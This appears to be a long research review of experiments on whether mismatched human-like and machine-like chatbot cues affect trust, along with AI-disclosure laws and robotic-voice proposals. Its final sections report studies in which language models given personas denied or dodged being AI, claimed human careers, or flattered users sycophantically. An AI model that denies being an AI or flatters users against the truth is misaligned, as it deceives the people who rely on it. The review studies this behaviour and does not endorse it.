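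So most of the label effect probably comes from people thinking less of AI in general or of AI empathy in particular. People may also object to the mismatch when a message claims to share a feeling, but label experiments alone can't measure how much this adds to the effect.

A better experiment would also include sympathy that makes no false claim, such as "I can't feel what you're feeling, but it makes sense that you're frightened." If people object to the false claim, this reply should earn more trust than "I feel sorry for you" from the same AI. If they just don't value a machine's sympathy, it should earn no more trust, and might earn less because it reminds them that they are talking to a machine.

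*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) combined real replies from ChatGPT and physicians with true and false labels, and asked about trust as well as empathy. But ChatGPT's replies differ from the physicians' in many ways besides their emotional claims, so this design can't isolate the effect of those claims.

### Claims of human experience

"I'm sorry to hear that" is so common that many people may not take it as a claim about feelings. A chatbot that says a film made it cry is harder to excuse. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, had people judge whether a machine could truthfully say the lines in about 900 short dialogues. In some datasets commonly used to train chatbots, people thought 20–30% of the lines were impossible for a machine. Imagining a futuristic humanoid robot instead of a digital assistant made only a marginal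 difference.

A machine that learns from human conversation will pick up many claims that can't be true of it, unless its developers prevent this. But people can recognise that such a claim is impossible and still trust the machine no less. They may treat it as a figure of speech, or as fiction they are happy to go along with.

The counselling experiment by Jang and colleagues is closer to a test of trust, because the robotic counsellor got lower ratings when it described a painful experience as its own than when it told the same story about someone else. Since a machine can honestly tell another person's story, this result is better evidence that people object to false claims than the label experiments are, although it comes from only one scripted chatbot.

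### The word "I"

When a chatbot calls itself "I", that is a much weaker claim than saying it has feelings, if it is a claim at all. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) studied this wording with 2,165 adults in the United States, who put 20 set questions to what looked like a language model. Everyone got the same answers, except that they began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

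The pronoun had no significant effect on how human-like or trustworthy people found the system overall. With so many participants, this is fairly good evidence that any overall effect of this small wording change is slight. The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate, but it didn't significantly change how trustworthy people found the system overall either.

The pronoun affected ratings of some answers, but in opposite directions. When the answers used "I", people rated those about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, and those about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers suggest that "I" may have sounded like an expert in the detailed answers about drugs, and like someone giving an opinion in the answers about careers. They had not predicted this reversal, and because the study compared three ratings on each of five topics,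 some differences could be due to chance.

If "I" seemed wrong coming from a machine, it should have lowered ratings on every topic. But the researchers acknowledge that participants may have ignored the opening phrase after reading it a few times. "Here's what I found" also doesn't imply a self or a point of view. "I think you should take the job" would be a stronger test, because "I" would then introduce an opinion rather than a search result.

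## Do mismatches matter in open conversation with language models?

Most of the chatbots described so far followed a script, and many participants only read or watched a conversation. A language model can answer whatever people type, so within a few minutes they can judge it by much more than a name, a picture and some prewritten lines. They may notice a mismatch more as the conversation goes on, or they may stop caring about it once they see how well the chatbot follows what they write.

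People's own accounts suggest they pay attention mostly to the conversation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, then asked them what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. These percentages are rough, because another language model sorted the answers and its labels matched those of human coders only moderately well. Still, someone who judges a chatbot by its flow and understanding may hardly notice whether the icon beside the text is a robot or a person.

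### A trust game in six countries

In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied two groups of cues in a 2 × 2 experiment. They had 2,400 people chat with GPT-4o in their own language, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and it never pretended to be human.

The first group of cues was surface design. The human-like version had a human emoji and a name (Alex or a local equivalent), wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies at a steady pace. The second group was sociability. The sociable version was warm and empathic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other kept to the facts and the task. The two mismatched chatbots combined the human-like design with the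 task-focused style, and the machine-like design with the sociable style.

Human-like design and sociability each raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Together they raised ratings by 0.39 points, about the sum of the two separate effects, so matching the cues gave no extra increase.

People also sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the least human-like one (d = 0.25). This may be weak evidence of trust, because the sociable version kept asking questions and people tend to answer them.

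The researchers measured behavioural trust with a game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points, which they could exchange for cash, and decided how many to send to the AI. The AI received three times that number and decided how many to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots (d = 0.002).

Both of these chatbots had matching cues, so we also need the comparisons that include the mismatched versions.

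Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used equivalence tests to rule out a difference as large as 0.20 standard deviations for every pair. The Bayes factors ranged from 11.9 to 34.6, meaning that the amounts people sent were about 12 to 35 times as likely if two versions earned equal trust as under the alternative the researchers tested.

These results also limit how much consistency could have mattered. If the first letter stands for surface design and the second for sociability, the advantage of consistency is the average of two differences between pairs:

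$$\frac{HH+MM}{2}-\frac{HM+MH}{2}=\frac{(HH-HM)+(MM-MH)}{2}$$

If neither difference on the right reaches 0.20 standard deviations, their average can't either. Consistency therefore had at most a small effect on how much money people entrusted to the chatbot. In Gong and Nass's study of talking faces, the effect on the trust questionnaire was about four times this limit. Chen and colleagues' insomnia experiment found a modest advantage in willingness to disclose (d of about 0.27), which was also above the limit.

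The paper does not report a test of the interaction between surface design and sociability. Such a test would directly address whether mismatches matter and, with about 600 people per version, would estimate the advantage of consistency to within about 0.08 standard deviations. The data are public, so another researcher could run it.

The mismatches in this study may have been too mild to bother anyone. The most and least human-like chatbots differed in perceived human-likeness by only about d = 0.3. GPT-4o is sociable by default, and the researchers changed only its instructions and presentation, so even the factual version may have been fairly pleasant. A robot emoji above a friendly message is a much weaker contradiction than a human face above "Please enter a question". The researchers don't report asking participants whether the cues seemed to clash.

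The conversations were also about safe, everyday topics, and the model dates from August 2024, so people's expectations of chatbots may have risen since.

### Different answers in Japan and Brazil

An overall average can hide opposite effects in different countries. In Japan, people who chatted with the businesslike Alex reported less trust than those who chatted with the fully machine-like version, and were less inclined to use the AI again or see it as a friend. In Brazil, human-like cues raised self-reported trust.

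The Japanese result involves the same kind of mismatch that did badly in the scripted experiments, a human-like appearance with an impersonal manner, but it is weak evidence. Each version had only about 100 people per country, so the study could reliably detect only differences of d = 0.40 or more. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the fully machine-like one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would be significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory and don't draw firm conclusions from them.

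The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be so familiar with human-like machines that they expect more of them and notice when one seems inauthentic. A simpler possibility is that the chatbot's informal language sounded rude, since Japanese speakers choose verb forms according to how polite they want to be, and the chatbot was talking to strangers without any warmth to soften its casual language. If so, the informal language itself was the problem, rather than its combination with the other cues. The study didn't test either explanation.

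In both countries, the researchers mention a change in how much trust people said they had, but no corresponding change in how much money they sent. Across all six countries combined, neither measure rose significantly. This could mean human-like cues affect people's opinions more than their behaviour, but both measures have problems.

Questionnaires can prompt opinions people would not otherwise have. In the first study, 75% of participants rated GPT-4o as conscious when they had to place it on a scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when explaining in their own words why it seemed human or not. Trust ratings may be just as weakly related to what people would do.

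The game has a different problem, because the researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points. Anyone who took this literally should have sent nothing, however trustworthy the chatbot had seemed, and others may have treated the game as a gamble. The game also measures whether people expect an AI to share its winnings, whereas most users need to know whether its information is right. Mou and colleagues' investment game is closer to ordinary use, because their students risked coins on the chatbot's advice.

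### Kai and InfoBot

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) compared two language-model chatbots that explained brain–computer interfaces to 868 adults in Germany. One, Kai, had a human avatar, wrote casual German in the first person, made remarks such as "good question" and asked a short question in each reply. The other, InfoBot, had a chip icon, wrote formally and never called itself "I".

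People rated parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of having a relationship with a media figure, 0.54 points higher for Kai on a five-point scale. Their ratings of trust, credibility, usefulness and intention to use such a system did not differ significantly.

Trust may have been slightly lower with Kai, although the result looks neutral. Before the chat, participants had read an article that stressed either the risks of AI or the progress it could bring. The published estimate, 0.15 points less trust with Kai on a seven-point scale, applies only to those who had read about the risks. Judging by the statistics, trust was about 0.17 points lower with Kai across both groups, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.32. This difference is very small and would not be statistically significant after a correction for the five outcomes that the researchers tested.

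The questions may also have missed an effect on trust in the chatbot itself. Silva Luna and colleagues asked about the chatbot when they measured parasocial interaction, but their trust items were about AI systems that provide scientific information. Someone could find Kai more trustworthy than most chatbots without rating AI systems in general any higher.

Even with better questions, this experiment could not have tested consistency, because Kai's cues were all human-like and InfoBot's were all machine-like. The researchers would have needed two more chatbots, one with Kai's avatar and InfoBot's wording, and the other with InfoBot's avatar and Kai's wording.

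In a companion experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 862 people read an article about a medical chatbot but not use the chatbot itself. When the article stressed risks, a paragraph describing the chatbot as precise and tireless raised trust by 0.48 points, and one describing it as personal and understanding raised trust by 0.28 points. When the article stressed progress, neither paragraph raised trust.

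Averaged over the two kinds of article, trust was about 0.16 points higher with machine-like cues than with human-like ones among readers, and about 0.17 points higher among people who chatted. These scores do not support the researchers' conclusion that people judge a chatbot more as a machine when reading and more as a social partner when conversing, though that may be true of how close people feel to it. People may slightly prefer a machine-like manner when they want an explanation of science, as the machine heuristic predicts.

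### Shifts in style and opinion

In an open conversation, one message can also clash with the next. *The Adaptation Paradox* tested a companion chatbot that adapted to users' language and left them less satisfied. It analysed their last five messages, mainly small words such as pronouns and articles, then gave the language model a new instruction for its next reply, such as to sound casual and social. Yet users thought the chatbot with a steady style had adapted to them more (4.14 out of 5, against 3.74).

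The difference in trust between the two styles fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The effect of style on trust also did not depend significantly on whether users had created an avatar, picked one or seen none. The researchers suggested that the shifting style seemed incoherent, but they arrived at this explanation only by exploring the data afterwards. The constant new instructions may instead have made the replies worse. Testing a chatbot that learned the user's style in the first few messages and then kept to it would show whether the shifting itself was the problem.

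In the six-country study, the sociable versions of GPT-4o also adapted to the user's style, and people entrusted no less money to them. But those versions were warmer too, which could have offset any harm from the adaptation.

In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people reported more trust in automation after using a chatbot with a flexible personality than before. The study didn't include a chatbot with a fixed personality for comparison, so the increase could have come from having a pleasant conversation rather than from the chatbot's flexibility.

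It is also unclear which traits people look for when they judge whether a chatbot's personality is coherent. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 395 people. A chatbot's personality affected satisfaction, social presence and willingness to keep using it, but extraversion was not a separate dimension in people's ratings. If people don't see extraversion as a distinct trait in chatbots, the clashes between extraverted and introverted cues in the early experiments may matter less for a language model.

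A chatbot can change its opinions as well as its style. Language models tend to flatter users and agree with them even at the expense of the truth, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which began by presenting both sides. It then either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral. The table shows how authentic the chatbot seemed to users, out of 7.

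| | Adopted the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The two more natural combinations, praise with agreement and a neutral tone with a balanced view, averaged 3.63, while the two less natural ones averaged 4.06. A preference for consistency predicts a crossover in the opposite direction. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal but suspect a motive when several come together. If so, consistent cues can make a chatbot seem less sincere when they all seem designed to please.

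The evidence for this is weak. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.033), and judging by the published standard errors, neither the loss of authenticity with praise nor the gain with a neutral tone would be significant by itself. Participants also rated the praising chatbot as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). Sun and Wang report the joint effect of praise and agreement on trust only indirectly, through authenticity, so it is unclear whether the trust scores followed the same pattern.

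If the pattern is real, the neutral version carries a risk. A chatbot that adopted the user's view without praise seemed at least as authentic as any other version, even though it had dropped half of the argument to suit the user. People may notice flattery more easily than a change of position.

### Familiarity and stakes

People who use AI every day might care less about a mismatch because they have seen many chatbots, or they might be quicker to spot one. Silva Luna and colleagues gave each participant a single score that combined their attitude to AI, their knowledge of it and their frequency of use. People with higher scores trusted AI more whether they had chatted with Kai or InfoBot, but the difference in trust between the two chatbots did not vary significantly with the score. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, heavy and light users of AI did not differ significantly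 in how human-like they found GPT-4o, and neither did men and women.

So experience seems to matter more for how much people trust AI in general than for how they respond to its human-like cues. But the German study's score includes liking AI, which is not the same as being used to it. Each of the study's two chatbots also had consistent cues, so the study can't show whether experienced users react differently to a mismatch.

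The stakes could matter more, since people chatting about recipes have little to lose by trusting the wrong chatbot. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found no effect of topic type on trust in more than 2,000 conversations between 115 people and language models. However, discussing a serious topic in an experiment doesn't put a person's money or health at risk.

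The chatbot's warmth and how well it seemed to understand the user's state of mind both affected trust in those conversations. In the six-country study, warmth had no overall effect on trust. One reason may be that the 115 participants in those conversations had about 17 each and could compare chatbots, as Ouyang and colleagues' students could, whereas people in the six-country study used only one. Most users of a bank's or clinic's chatbot also deal with only one.

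Where the stakes are high, the user's knowledge of the subject may matter as well. In a financial-advice experiment with 1,256 participants by Reani and colleagues, people who knew little about finance saw less risk in following the advice if they found the chatbot more human-like, partly because they thought it more competent and reliable. People who knew a lot about finance saw more risk if they found it more human-like. An experienced investor may think a chatty manner is out of place in a financial adviser, while a beginner may take it as a good sign. But this analysis compares people who found the chatbot more or less human-like, so other differences between them could explain the result.

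## Should a chatbot that says it is an AI also look and sound like one?

Designers have three broad options. They can make a chatbot human-like in every respect, including what it says about itself, or machine-like in every respect. They can also give it a human-like manner but have it tell users plainly that it is an AI, which creates a mismatch between its stated identity and its behaviour.

### The case for each design

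Fully human-like chatbots often get good ratings, and they did best in both the insomnia experiment and the eye-tracking experiment. If the chatbot also hides that it is a program, the company avoids the loss of sales that an AI label can cause. Some users also want the illusion of talking to a person. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that reminders of what a chatbot is can spoil role-play and conversations with AI companions.

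That defence applies only to people who know what they have chosen. Someone who phones a clinic and thinks a receptionist has answered hasn't agreed to any illusion, and may reveal things they would not tell a program.

A fully machine-like chatbot is hard to mistake for a person, even if the user missed the AI label. Its consistency may also help, since Gong and Nass's students reported as much trust in the fully synthetic interviewer as in the fully human one. Another reason to prefer this design, given in Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, is that emotional attachment can lead people to trust a chatbot's content too much. But in the pizza and freight experiments, chatbots labelled as AI did better with a human-like manner than with a plain one.

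A chatbot that is openly an AI but has a human-like manner is also the easiest kind to build with a language model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Human-like behaviour is therefore the default. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says that the company trains its model Claude to be warm and conversational, but that this only partly explains Claude's human-like behaviour. For example, Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, which Anthropic is unlikely to have trained it to say. A developer who wanted a consistently machine-like assistant would have to train against this tendency.

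When a chatbot is labeled as an AI but acts like a human, the main danger may be that people forget the label because the mismatch doesn't bother them enough.

### Disclosure laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system learn that it is one, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. They must learn this by the first interaction at the latest. The article does not require the system to look or sound like a machine. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), its transparency rules cover AI systems whatever their risk category, and recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency rules.

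California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies give the notice even if they think most users don't need it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that they are talking to an AI. Under the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required this reminder for all users.

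New York requires operators of AI companions to notify all users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice doesn't have to include anything else. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), operators must give it at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

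The EU and Californian rules require a notice on a chatbot that could pass for a person, but may not require one on a chatbot that is obviously a machine. They therefore put the AI label on the chatbots whose other cues are least consistent with it. This mismatch makes sense if the purpose is to inform people, since these are the chatbots most likely to be mistaken for a person.

### Do reminders change trust or attachment?

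In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores defends repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to an AI. He accepts that users know this, but says they start to treat it as human anyway. The reminders are meant to interrupt that process before users become attached.

In a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the benefit of reminding people that a chatbot isn't human. Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence does not support the idea that remembering this keeps people from becoming attached. People may even confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. If so, a reminder might encourage them to confide more.

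The researchers also think reminders could hurt people who depend on a chatbot for support and are already sad that it isn't human. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their concern that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and had written about wanting to join the chatbot. One message can't show that reminders cause harm, but it is a reason to study them before making them more frequent. The researchers think the risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation, which a fixed three-hour timer doesn't adjust for. MSUToday (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

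The pizza experiments and *CompanionSim* suggest that reminders can lower trust, but they don't show whether people become less attached over months of use. The small experiment with "Sam" and "Chatbot D12" gives Bores some support, because the label seemed to affect even people who had guessed the truth.

Even if an interruption works, a three-hour timer will miss many people. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every evening will see only the opening notice. Gausen and colleagues say such notices can lose their effect as people get used to them, and show notices from Character.AI and Claude that are in very small print. A useful trial would randomly assign regular users to different notice schedules, then compare their loneliness and dependence after several months.

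Gausen and colleagues recommend disclosure on request, in which a chatbot can play any role but must say that it is an AI whenever someone asks directly. It would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it could stay in character when asked "Are you my girlfriend?" because that question is about the role. Users who want immersion could still check whenever they liked. Disclosure on request does not protect people who never think to ask, such as the victim of a scam call in a relative's cloned voice, so they propose using it alongside visible labels.

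### Should machines sound like machines?

Telephone listeners can't see a label identifying a voice as AI, and those who join late will miss a spoken notice. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan therefore propose, in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), that every talking AI should have a robotic voice. Listeners could recognize the voice in any language and from a one-second clip, and it would not limit what the AI could say.

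They would produce it with a ring modulator, the device behind the voices of the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. It multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady low tone. If part of the voice has frequency $v$ and the tone has frequency $f$, the result contains two new frequencies:

$$\cos(2\pi vt)\cos(2\pi ft)=\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi(v-f)t)+\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi(v+f)t)$$

With a 30 Hz tone, for example, a 200 Hz component becomes a pair at 170 and 230 Hz. The frequencies in a sung or spoken vowel are normally multiples of one pitch, but the new ones generally aren't, so the voice sounds metallic. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. The effect takes little computation and works in real time, and people associate it with robots after decades of hearing it in film and television.

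Several readers of Schneier on Security thought the sound clips in their essay sounded like a bad connection or heavily compressed audio. If that reaction is common, the signal fails to do what it is mainly for, which is to tell listeners that the voice is an AI. Some readers found the clips unpleasant, and one with slightly impaired hearing could barely understand the stronger version. That matters because older people and people with poor eyesight may depend on voice services. The book-review experiment by Gong and Nass also showed how much people lose when a voice is hard to follow, though its speech synthesiser was much cruder.

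Another objection to requiring AI voices to sound robotic is that only honest companies would comply. Schneier and Raghavan expect this, but argue that the rule would still help because most AI speech will come from major companies' services. The rule could also make scams easier, because people who learn that AI voices sound robotic may take a natural voice as proof that a person is calling.

Readers suggested a spoken notice at the start of the call, a duller voice, or a law against AI systems that lie when someone asks what they are. The EU already requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, and FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives 2 December 2026 as the end of the grace period for older systems. This mark doesn't make the voice less pleasant, but a person on the phone can't hear it.

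A robotic voice could also make an AI less persuasive. *What should the norms around AI voices be*, a forum discussion, raises the concern that companies could test slight variations of a voice to increase engagement and end up with very persuasive ones. A notice at the start of a call would do little to make such voices less persuasive. Schneier and Raghavan's proposal to modulate AI voices might help, but they offer no experiment on whether people trust a modulated voice less, or whether they trust it less often when it is wrong.

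### Trust that fits the system's reliability

Most experiments on cue consistency treat higher trust as the better result. Higher trust is better for users only if it is warranted, meaning that they rely on the chatbot where it is reliable and check its answers where it is not.

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones. Users can't tell which answers are wrong, and they follow 70% of the 200 answers. A friendlier persona raises this to 80%. Another version keeps the plain manner but warns users when a question is hard, so they follow 90% of the answers to easy questions and 50% of the answers to hard ones. These invented figures give the following results.

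| | Right answers followed (of 150) | Wrong answers followed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 105 | 35 |
| Friendlier chatbot | 120 | 40 |
| Plain chatbot with warnings | 111 | 29 |

The friendlier persona leads users to follow 15 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones. This leaves users worse off if following a wrong answer harms them more than three times as much as following a right one helps, which is plausible for advice about medicines or investments. The warnings lead users to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, without increasing the total number they follow.

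A consistent persona would carry the same risk as a friendly one. It could raise trust even though a match between a chatbot's face and its wording doesn't show whether its answers are correct. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) describes a similar risk from an authoritative manner. In an experiment by Metzger and colleagues, an authoritative conversational style raised trust, and warning people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it.

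Machine-like cues can also lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should, since many people think of machines as precise and objective. An AI label doesn't help much either, because good and bad language models carry the same one. It can make people more or less cautious overall, but it can't help them judge when caution is needed. A warning attached to a particular doubtful answer can, if the chatbot estimates its own reliability well.

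### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers' rules favour a chatbot that is open about being an AI but has a human-like manner. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The word "sincerely" allows for role-play that the user has asked for, whereas Gausen and colleagues would want a truthful answer to a direct question even then. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not pretend to be human or to have feelings, but should respond naturally to pleasantries.

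Models don't always follow such rules when a business or user gives them a persona. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models 20 versions of the question "are you an AI?" under 35 sets of instructions. With neutral instructions, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, reduced the disclosure rate to under 50% for most models. An instruction to stay in character reduced it further, and an explicit order not to admit to being an AI reduced it to below 1.5% for every model. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to instructions containing such an order raised the rate, but it remained below 25%.

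The researchers counted vague or evasive answers as failures, as well as claims to be human, so these figures do not show how often the models claimed to be human. Some did, including one that replied, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy."

Diep tested 16 models with openly available weights, asking about their expertise rather than directly whether they were AI. Under neutral instructions, at least 99.8% of answers acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. With a professional persona, 36.2% did, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models described attending medical school and training as surgeons. They were roughly following their instructions, which said the "neurosurgeon" had 25 years of experience, but their answers would mislead a patient just as much.

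A separate experiment shows that a simple instruction can fix part of the problem. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Apparently, the instruction had to refer specifically to the models' own identity to have a large effect.

Both studies used models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, that companies have since replaced with better ones, so the exact rates may be out of date. The gap between neutral instructions and a persona is the more useful finding, because businesses usually give their chatbots a name and a job.

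A model's character can also change without any instruction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes language models' traits as "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly", citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 called itself Sydney and told users it loved them. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore learn to be open about its identity when acting as a general assistant and still be evasive when acting as Jane.

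Some kinds of training carry over better to new situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) found that training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour in situations very unlike the training material. Teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others worked better than only showing it examples of good behaviour. These results are about alignment in general, so a company that gives its chatbot a human name can't assume they extend to questions about identity. Gausen and colleagues have released their test, so the company can ask its own chatbot the same 20 questions, using the instructions the chatbot runs on in practice.
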